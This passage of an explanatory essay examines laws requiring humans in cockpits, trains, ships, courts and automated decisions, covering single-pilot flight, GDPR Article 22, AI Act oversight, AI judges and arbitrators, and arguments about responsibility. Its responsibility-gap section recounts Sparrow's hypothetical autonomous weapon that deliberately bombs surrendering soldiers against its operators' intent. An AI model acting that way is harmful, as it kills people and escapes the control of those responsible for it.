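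Rutten and colleagues were also sceptical about the savings. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported that airlines could send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four. On a ten-hour flight with three pilots, dropping one would save ten of thirty paid hours. But the law also limits how long a crew may be on duty, and Rutten and colleagues assumed that those limits would stay. Unless the limits changed too, an airline would gain almost nothing from letting one pilot sleep, yet it would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

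### What would reopen the question

EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It wants a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and performance, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove the safety benefit with data from ordinary two-pilot flights, so aircraft with this equipment would still carry two pilots for some years, though it might eventually replace one of them.

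EASA had already delayed its decision on reduced-crew operations (RCO) from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American pilots' union, warned in *RCO update the fight to keep two pilots on the flight deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews continued even after EASA shifted its rulemaking to cockpit technology.

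Flying the whole route with one pilot would require far more automation. If the pilot collapsed just after take-off, the aircraft would have to climb, choose an airport, fly there and land on its own. Rutten and colleagues therefore concluded that it would need to be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor, and would be useful for making decisions in situations that nobody had foreseen. An aircraft that is safe with one pilot is thus nearly safe with none, so it would be awkward for the law to allow the first but not the second.

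The same report discusses possible replacements for the second pilot. A flight attendant trained as a backup would have to keep up a pilot's skills without flying. A ground operator assigned to each flight would save no labour and would make communication harder. A ground operator who supervised several flights would save labour, but would depend on a secure radio link and might be bored for hours before a sudden emergency. Only this last arrangement would let one hour of a person's work cover several hours of flying, as with the operator with ten vehicles.

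In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA, in its latest concept paper on artificial intelligence, foresaw uses in which the human user is remote or "not present during the operation". The paper covers aviation generally, including work at airports, and does not propose airliners without pilots.

### Why the FAA ended its exemptions for Cessna jets

The United States has meanwhile become stricter about one group of business jets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published on 28 September, ended exemptions that had let pilots fly alone in jets that otherwise require two pilots. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026).

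Cessna's Citation 500 series includes lighter models that one pilot may fly with the right equipment, and heavier ones that the FAA certified for two. In 1984 the agency gave Cessna an exemption that let one pilot fly the heavier models. The FAA said that no data showed a loss of safety, that operators would save money, and that the flights would provide evidence for a possible general rule. It later gave similar exemptions to training companies, which could then approve individual pilots.

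A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device, and examiners who had falsified checks. Thirteen of fourteen exemption holders in one category of training provider lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The FAA also objected to the scheme's design, because the training company that held the exemption had no further contact with the pilots who relied on it, so a pilot might not know when it had lapsed.

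In the FAA's figures, the heavier Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate, over 18 years, of comparable Cessnas certified for one pilot. Both groups had only one pilot per aircraft, so the comparison doesn't show how much a second pilot helps. The rate also counts accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so it would be higher for a group that flew more. The FAA also mentioned two accidents in 2025, one of which killed all six people on board. The pilot in that crash had received an improper check six months earlier, but investigators had not yet determined the cause of either accident.

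The decision does not affect most single-pilot flying. Under the eCFR, a person may still fly without a second in command if the aircraft is certified for one pilot. The attempt to replace the second pilot with training and paperwork failed. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit, but the FAA took decades to discover that many of the checks used in place of a second pilot were worthless.

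### The unions' case, and the reply that it protects jobs

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced that it was joining the pilots' campaign in a press release of 6 December 2026, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argued that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload in an emergency and can take over from each other. Sara Nelson, who leads the US flight attendants' union, called the manufacturers' proposals cost-cutting presented as progress.

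Critics reply that the unions are protecting jobs, and the unions are open about it. On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF describes smaller crews as the "leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". This doesn't refute the safety argument, because the European researchers had no jobs to defend and found the same gaps in detecting illness and catching errors.

If the gaps closed, EASA would look at new evidence, but the unions would still want at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The federation's aviation director said that AI must support a two-pilot crew, not replace it. If a monitor could detect a collapsing pilot in five seconds and the aircraft could then land itself more reliably than a person, the safety argument for a second pilot would be much weaker, but the argument for protecting jobs would be just as strong.

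The dispute has already limited publicity for the research. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) states that the subject was so sensitive that the European project stayed off LinkedIn and did not present at public events. EASA also asked the team to stop promoting its own website.

### How airliners lost the flight engineer

Airliners used to carry at least one more person in the cockpit. The flight engineer sat at a separate panel and managed the engines, fuel, electricity and hydraulics. From the late 1940s, US rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. Some early jets carried four people in the cockpit because the pilots' and engineers' unions both claimed the third seat. In 1961, a commission appointed by President Kennedy recommended a crew of three, with protection for the engineers' jobs.

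In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, under which it certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. ALPA still wanted a third pilot on the 737, and United Airlines carried one for more than a decade.

The argument peaked when Boeing and its rivals were developing new jets with computers that monitored the aircraft's systems. A task force appointed by President Reagan reported in July 1981 that safety did not justify a third crew member on these aircraft. ALPA accepted the finding. Boeing, which had been building the first 767s with an engineer's station, converted about thirty of them for two pilots. Ansett, an Australian airline, still took its 767s with a third seat because of a union agreement.

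Two things made this bargain easier than the present one. Engineers could keep working on older aircraft, which stayed in service for decades, so the airlines didn't need to dismiss them all at once. Machines could also take over most of the engineer's work, such as balancing fuel between tanks. But much of a second pilot's value comes from being another person who is awake and can disagree, and it is harder to automate that and to prove that the automation works.

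### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the fire and tend the boiler. A diesel has neither, but American railways employed firemen on diesels for decades, mainly because a 1937 contract with the firemen's union required one on most diesel locomotives. The railways agreed to this when there were still very few diesels. Some states also had "full-crew" laws that fixed the number of people on a train.

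By the late 1950s diesels had replaced nearly all the steam engines, and the railways called the firemen's jobs featherbedding, meaning pay for unnecessary work. The union answered that a second person keeping watch in the cab prevented accidents. In 1962 a presidential commission found that freight and yard diesels could run safely without firemen, partly because another crew member could keep lookout. The union rejected this finding, and a national strike loomed.

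In August 1963, Congress passed a law sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish about nine in ten firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, but long-serving firemen could stay until they retired or moved to other work, and others received severance pay. California's voters repealed their state's full-crew law in 1964. The two sides reached a lasting national settlement only in 1972, about 35 years after the original agreement.

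The evidence in this case was unusually clear, because there was no longer a fire to tend. Even so, removing the post took an official finding, an act of Congress, compensation and a generation of retirements.

### Two people on an American freight train, one on a European one

American freight crews kept shrinking after the firemen left, from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. Radios and automatic devices at the end of the train replaced the crew in the caboose, and railways paid the remaining workers extra to accept smaller crews. Unions and employers negotiated most of these cuts, and federal law set no general minimum crew size.

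Calls for a minimum train crew size grew after July 2013, when an unattended oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. The train had been running with a single crew member. In 2016 the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum, but conceded it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under the first Trump administration, then adopted a similar rule in April 2024 under President Biden. The rule has exceptions, mainly for small railways and certain kinds of operation, and a railway can apply to run other trains with one person if it submits a risk assessment.

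The railways challenged the rule and lost. Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reported in 2026 that a divided federal appeals court found the agency had reasonably justified the rule on safety grounds. The court could find this without deciding that two people are safer than one. The accident data did not improve much between 2016 and 2024, so crew size has depended at least as much on who ran the agency as on new evidence.

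In Europe a freight train commonly runs with one driver. EU law requires the driver to hold a licence and certificates for the route and the type of train, but it sets no general minimum crew. Operators must manage the risks under national supervision, and equipment that stops the train if the driver fails to respond reduces the danger from illness. American freight trains are often much longer, so a conductor has more to do when something breaks two miles behind the locomotive. But the difference in crew size also reflects different union agreements.

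Southern, a British commuter train operator, struck such a bargain with its drivers' union in 2017. The year before, it had given drivers control of the doors and ended the guards' traditional role, and long strikes followed. The rail regulator considered driver-controlled doors safe with suitable equipment and procedures. The union settled for a pay rise of 28.5% over five years and a second trained person on board except in exceptional circumstances. In those circumstances Southern could run a train without the second person, but it usually still paid for one.

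### A ship's master who may be ashore

Ships have the oldest version of this requirement, and it may be the easiest to loosen. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every country to put each ship flying its flag "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. It doesn't explicitly require the master to be on board.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has used that room in its code for autonomous cargo ships. In 2023, its working group on the legal questions agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however advanced the technology. The master need not be on board, but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time.

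Under the timetable that the organization's safety committee set in June 2025, a voluntary version of the code was due for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory version would follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, each country decides what to allow in its own waters and on ships flying its flag, within the existing treaties.

Moving the master ashore saves little human time by itself. If each ship must always have its own master on duty, a twenty-day voyage takes 480 hours of masters' time, worked in shifts. If one master may command four ships at once, that falls to 120 hours per ship, and with twenty ships to 24. A country could require a human master for every voyage and still remove most of the masters' labour if it let one person command several ships at once.

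## Deciding: judges and officials

A judge who lets someone else pick the winner has not met a decision requirement, even if the pick was right. By contrast, an engineer may seal a bridge that software designed, and a ship's master may leave the steering to an autopilot. Many courts now let judges use AI for summaries, and some allow it for drafting, so how much human time the rule requires depends on how much a person must read and think before the choice counts as their own.

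### Where the law says that a judge is human

The US Constitution doesn't explicitly require federal judges to be human, and it sets no requirement for a law degree, a minimum age or citizenship. It gives federal judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive a salary that Congress can't reduce. A statute also requires each judge to swear an oath. A court would almost certainly infer from these provisions that a judge must be a person.

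Other countries come closer to saying that judges must be human, because they set qualifications that only a human could meet. India's constitution requires a Supreme Court judge to be a citizen who has served as a High Court judge or practised as an advocate for a set number of years, or who is a distinguished jurist. Brazil's constitution requires career judges to be recruited by public examination from law graduates with at least three years of legal work. China's Judges Law requires Chinese nationality and physical fitness for the job.

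Legislatures can still take a class of cases away from judges. In 2022 the UK Parliament allowed automatic online convictions for minor offences that can't lead to prison, such as fare evasion. A defendant who pleads guilty online and opts in receives a conviction and a fixed penalty without a magistrate looking at the case. The scheme covers only offences that ministers specify, and a magistrates' court can set aside an unjust conviction. These cases leave little to decide, because the defendant has admitted the facts and the penalty is fixed.

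### What courts have told judges about AI

Most guidance on AI comes from judges' governing bodies, not from rulings in disputed cases. China's Supreme People's Court issued the broadest statement in December 2022. The statement allows AI to help find similar cases and prepare documents, but not to decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they remain responsible for their decisions.

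Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted a resolution on AI in March 2025. Judges may use generative AI to help write decisions, but they may not let it decide on its own. They must guide, check and revise its work, and they remain fully responsible for the result. A judge may choose whether to mention the AI in the decision, but the court's internal system must record its use.

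Kerala's High Court, which supervises the Indian state's lower courts, adopted a stricter policy in July 2025. The policy forbids the district judiciary from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Judges may use approved tools for limited purposes, but must check the output.

Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, according to guidance that the judiciary first issued in 2023 and revised twice in 2025. The guidance describes summarising as a possible use of AI but advises against relying on AI for legal analysis. Judges don't generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, but one tax judge, Christopher McNall, explained in 2025 that he had used AI to summarise the papers in a dispute over documents. He added that he alone had weighed the arguments.

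In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which runs support services for the federal courts, issued interim guidance. The guidance permits experiments with AI but cautions judges against delegating core functions to it, including deciding cases. Individual courts may set stricter rules.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has gone beyond advice and ruled on a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had ordered an autistic boy's insurer to cover his treatment without charging him fees, and had included answers from ChatGPT in the ruling. In 2024 the court held that using ChatGPT this way did not violate due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting it. The court also said that AI can't replace a judge, and ordered the judiciary to write guidelines.

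These bodies agree that a person must decide, but they differ on how much of the drafting AI may do. In Brazil, a judge could spend an hour correcting an AI draft of a decision that would have taken the judge a day to write. A judge following Kerala's policy would have to work out the findings without AI. None of the rules includes an accuracy test that would let AI replace the judge if it passed, and the Chinese one explicitly excludes that possibility.

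### Experiments that put AI in the judge's place

The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran ran two experiments comparing AI models with real judges. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. In the case, a general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to show that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

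The original researchers varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that was not supposed to matter legally. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times.

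GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model always upheld the conviction, but only 40% of the judges did. When he was unsympathetic, all the judges upheld it, and the model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Law students in a follow-up study had behaved much like the model. The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy, so a reader could not have learned from them what had influenced the decisions.

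The study was small, with about eight judges for each version, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. A judge might also reasonably treat remorse as some evidence of the defendant's earlier intentions. The judges could read the full trial judgment, but at about 164,000 words it was too long for the model, which used its own summaries instead.

In the second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same briefs and legal materials that 61 federal judges had received about a more ordinary dispute, a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

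In half the versions the case was in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half it was in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied the accident's location and which party was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all.

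GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for a particular party didn't explain the judges' choices, but dislike of the cap might. If they had followed the law, 46% of them would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. They departed further from the law under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule, as one would expect if they were using their discretion to avoid a result they thought unjust.

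Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate, because a standard gives a judge room to depart from the usual answer. Posner and Saran are unsure that South Dakota law required the answer they scored as correct. That defence is weaker in Wyoming, where the law is a rule. When the rule called for the cap and the injured passenger was the sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges followed it, though that group included only a handful of judges.

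The result also depends on the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges, and GPT-4o avoided the cap much as the judges had. In other research that Posner and Saran review, some models of GPT-4o's generation gave inconsistent answers to the same legal dispute in up to half of queries. Also, 200 runs of one model are not independent in the way 200 judges would be, so if every court used the same model and it applied a doctrine wrongly, it could repeat the mistake in every case.

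A good model already follows the law more reliably than federal judges do when the record is fixed and there is a single legal question. The experiments did not test whether it can assess a witness, run a hearing or resolve disputed facts. They also cannot settle whether the most faithful rule-follower is the best judge, or whether people have a moral claim to a human one. But they weaken the argument that judges must be human because people apply rules more accurately.

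### Officials who must decide in person

Officials make far more decisions than judges do about people's benefits, taxes and permits. Some statutes name the official who must decide, and a decision by the wrong person can be void even if it was sensible. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The law had required the Secretary of State to consider personally whether to detain him, but a junior minister had done it instead. The detention was therefore unlawful, so Adams could not be guilty of trying to escape from lawful custody.

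In 1936, the US Supreme Court considered how much the named official must do personally. Livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards claimed that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it let subordinates gather, sift and analyse the evidence first. An AI summary fits quite easily into that arrangement, provided the official then weighs the evidence.

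The same dispute returned in 1941, after a lower court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how he reached his decision. The Supreme Court disapproved, saying that courts should not probe an official's mental processes. An official must really consider the matter, but an outsider will usually find it hard to prove that the official didn't.

The Australian tax office sent Anthony Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then told him it had not decided to cancel the interest. In 2018, a majority of the Full Federal Court agreed that there had been no decision, because a decision requires a mental process as well as a letter announcing the result. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions, and that people should be able to rely on such letters.

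Parliaments can remove the need for a human to decide by authorising computers to do so. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative acts since 2017, but only where another legal provision permits them and the official would have no discretion. A fixed tax calculation can qualify, but a decision on whether hardship justifies an exception can't unless the legislature writes a different rule.

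### When a credit score is itself a decision

The best-known European restriction, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers private companies as well as the state. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A loan refusal is a typical example, but a film recommendation is not covered.

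A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Those exceptions greatly reduce the amount of human work. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year, and an officer needs half an hour to decide each one. That takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time officers. If an exception lets software decide and 1% of applicants ask for a human review of the same length, the work falls to 500 hours, which one part-time officer can handle. The law still guarantees a human review to everyone who asks.

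In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. She asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the borrower would have to ask the bank to explain a score whose workings the bank didn't know, while the bureau that did know would owe her no explanation.

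The judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so the company must comply even if the person never objects. A bank can't avoid the prohibition merely by putting a clerk between the score and the refusal letter. It can try to rely on one of the exceptions, or have staff examine enough other evidence that the score no longer determines the outcome.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

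In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would say when automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Many national governments also disliked the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that kept the prohibition but clarified that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That clarification could matter more to employers than the structure of the article. Without it, a strict regulator can argue that automation is never necessary for a loan, since bank staff made such decisions for centuries.

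The changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and that negotiations between the institutions can then begin. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the original wording of Article 22 continues to apply, as it has since May 2018.

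### Britain's new rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three European exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

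The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. A company that uses somebody's health records normally can't leave a significant decision to software, and the main exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest. A lender that uses only income and payment history has much more freedom to automate its decisions.

The UK act also defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which means automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The government can add detail by regulation. For ordinary data, Britain now permits solely automated decisions, which it used to restrict, but gives people a right of appeal to a human. A company that automates no longer needs a human for every case, but it still needs some to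 handle appeals.

### The duty to make AI possible to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit assessment, hiring, education and helping judges to apply the law.

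Bauer (2026) emphasises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the AI, not just one who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that this ability is hard to verify. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained a supervisor, but not whether the supervisor could spot a bad decision.

Article 14 generally requires only monitoring, but it goes further when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Elsewhere, better software does not reduce the number of people required, as with an airliner's two pilots.

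For other high-risk systems, the amount of human time needed depends on when supervision happens. Baum and Laux distinguish watching a system live, reviewing its past decisions to correct later ones, and setting limits before it runs. Each week, one person could review a sample drawn from a million decisions, or they could set limits for all of them in an afternoon. But only live supervision can stop a particular bad decision from taking effect. Article 14 doesn't specify which method is enough for which system. It requires measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

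None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first major amendment of the AI Act, entered into force in July. National Law Review reported that the regulation delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Original text in force | Parliament's position on the changes expected in February 2027 |
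| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since February 2026 | Government may define meaningful human involvement further |
| AI Act, Article 14: stand-alone high-risk systems | Adopted, not yet applicable | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: AI in regulated products | Adopted, not yet applicable | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

### A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it

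Such a judge would break the guidance in every country described above, but the judgment might still be valid. Busy US trial judges have often adopted drafts by the parties' lawyers word for word. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised the practice but held that the findings were still those of the court, and that an appeal court could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong. A judge who signed an AI draft could expect similar treatment, at least if nobody could show that the judge hadn't read it.

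Judges have already issued faulty orders that other people drafted, in at least two cases with AI. In July 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate each withdrew an order that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review. That summer, a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on cases that didn't exist. The judge had signed a draft prepared by the winning side's lawyer.

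In all three cases, mistakes revealed that AI had drafted the text. If an AI draft had no mistakes, the losing party would have no sign that AI had been used, and courts rarely allow questions about how a judge reached a decision. Brazil's internal records could show that a judge had used AI, and perhaps how soon afterwards the judgment appeared, but not how carefully the judge had read the draft.

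The main question the rules leave open is how much a judge must read. A judge might read the AI draft but not the evidence, or read an AI summary of the evidence and write the judgment alone. In the second case the judge makes the choice but, in Baum and Laux's terms, forms it through the machine, and will miss whatever the summary left out. If courts accept that, a case that once took a week of a judge's time might take an hour, but AI will save much less time if courts require judges to read the full record.

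### An official who sees only a score

Suppose a housing officer refuses a tenancy after seeing only the applicant's name and a risk score of 38 out of 100. The refusal would probably count as solely automated, even though a person formally made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data, and this officer has almost none to consider. After the SCHUFA ruling, producing the score might count as a decision too.

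In Britain the officer's involvement would probably not be meaningful either, but the landlord could still make the decision lawfully if it used no sensitive data and offered the applicant the required safeguards. The landlord could then remove the officer and keep somebody to handle complaints, whereas a European landlord without an exception has to give the officer the file and time to read it.

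US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, though courts have set limits in particular settings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a commercial program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the company kept the formula secret. The judge could not let the prediction determine the sentence and had to give independent reasons for the sentence.

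Neither the SCHUFA ruling nor *Loomis* sets a numerical limit on how much officials may rely on a score. If officials follow the score in 99% of cases, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. As the software improves, a conscientious official will agree with it more often, and the agreement rate will be weaker evidence of whether the official checked. A regulator would have to look at what information the officials had and how long they spent on each case.

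### An AI arbitrator that both sides chose

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision of someone they have chosen instead of going to court. If two companies both accept the risks of having an AI system settle their dispute, there is less reason to protect them. Some countries still don't allow it. France's code of civil procedure permits only a natural person to arbitrate domestic cases, and Dutch law also refers to natural persons.

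England and the United States leave more room for argument. The English Arbitration Act 1996 says that an arbitrator's authority "is personal and ceases on his death", which implies a human. The US Federal Arbitration Act lets the parties choose how to appoint an arbitrator and doesn't define one. If they chose a machine, a court might accept the choice or rule that "arbitrator" has always meant a person.

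The uncertainty matters because the New York Convention of 1958 generally requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards without rehearing the dispute. A court could refuse if it thought that an AI decision was not an award, or that enforcing it would violate public policy. The winner might then have to sue for breach of the agreement to accept the AI's answer. That claim could well succeed, since contracts often let a formula or an outside expert set a price. But it would be slower, and the winner would lose the convention's protection abroad.

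If one party is an individual in the EU, Article 22 may also apply. Explicit consent would allow the automated decision, but the individual would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result. It is unclear how these rights fit with an award that is supposed to be final. The AI Act also treats systems that apply the law in arbitration as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so these systems will have to allow for human oversight from December 2027.

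The American Arbitration Association has avoided most of these problems by leaving the final step to a person. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. The award is then as enforceable as any other, and the parties pay for a few hours of the arbitrator's time instead of the time needed to do all the work.

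## The reasons for requiring a human, once AI does the work better

The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator issue its AI-drafted awards so that courts will enforce them. That doesn't explain why the law should require a human. Lawmakers and scholars usually give one of five reasons: a person catches the machine's mistakes, has something to lose, has the standing to judge another person, can hear an appeal, or protects against faults that nobody has found yet.

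All five reasons were easy to accept while people did the work better. To see which still hold, suppose an AI system makes fewer and less serious errors than the best human at the same task. This is plausible for some tasks, given GPT-5's perfect score in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment.

### Catching mistakes

Machines make mistakes, and a competent person who checks their work will catch some of them. According to the argument from accuracy, results will therefore be better with a human check than without one.

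A better machine still makes some mistakes, so that premise holds. The argument also assumes, usually implicitly, that the person will rarely overturn a correct decision. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of those errors but also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which creates 99 new errors and raises the total from 100 to 159. To reduce the total, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 40 correct decisions, or about 0.4% of them. If the machine made only ten errors, the same reviewer would catch four, and the limit would fall to about 0.04%.

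A reviewer can catch some of the machine's mistakes even if the machine is better overall. A clerk who knows nothing about credit can still notice that the file belongs to a different applicant. But as the machine improves, the reviewer needs to be more restrained about overruling it.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes the same point with the US federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps too. More variation doesn't prove more error, because the judges may have been responding to real differences between offenders, though Huq doubts that they were.

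Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to this kind of comparison. They argue that automated decisions rely on what software can count, which changes the nature of the decision. A parole board might want to know whether a prisoner has changed, while the software predicts whether the police will arrest him again within two years. A machine could predict rearrest almost perfectly and still be poor at judging whether he has changed.

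This is a good reason to doubt claims that AI does better, but it doesn't apply if the AI really is better at the decision the law asks for. When a decision has no agreed right answer, "fewer errors" has no clear meaning, so accuracy can't be the reason for requiring a person there either.

Even where a second check is worthwhile, the best checker may be another AI system with a different design. Accuracy is therefore a reason to require a good checker, which might no longer be a human.

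### Having something to lose

People take more care when they will suffer for a bad result. Software has no savings, licence or freedom to lose. So, the argument goes, a person who has them must be accountable for each result.

An AI system can be accurate without fear of punishment, but the companies that build and use it still need a reason to test it properly, so somebody must have something to lose if it makes mistakes. That is a weak argument for requiring a natural person to be accountable for every result.

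Suppose a faulty bridge does $10 million of harm, and extra testing would cut the chance of a fault by one in 10,000 per design. The testing prevents $1,000 of expected harm per design, so a company that must pay for all the harm has reason to spend up to $1,000 on it. An engineer with $500,000 in savings can lose only that much money, so the same testing is worth $50 to the engineer, plus whatever the engineer would pay to protect their career. Company liability gives the stronger incentive here, provided the law makes the company pay and the company has the money.

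Some philosophers think liability doesn't address the real problem. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either of them.

Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one deliberately bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmer didn't choose this, the commanding officer didn't order it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

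John Danaher described a *retribution gap* in 2016. After a serious wrong, people want to see a culprit punished, and compensation doesn't satisfy that wish. If a robot causes the harm, it isn't a fit subject for punishment, and the people who built or deployed it may not deserve to be punished. Danaher warned that the public might then pick a scapegoat. He also saw an opportunity for those who want less emphasis on retribution in the law.

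Making companies liable does much to ensure that someone pays for harm, because courts can order a company to pay without showing that any individual was to blame. But victims still have nobody to condemn, since a fine falls on shareholders. How much that matters depends on whether punishment has value apart from preventing harm, and people have disagreed about this for centuries.

A compulsory signature settles in advance who will be blamed if the work fails, but by Matthias's test the blame is fair only if the signer could have found the fault. As AI improves and simple errors disappear, the faults that remain will tend to be those a signer is least likely to notice. An engineer imprisoned for a hidden flaw in a design that passed every known check would be the kind of scapegoat Danaher describes.

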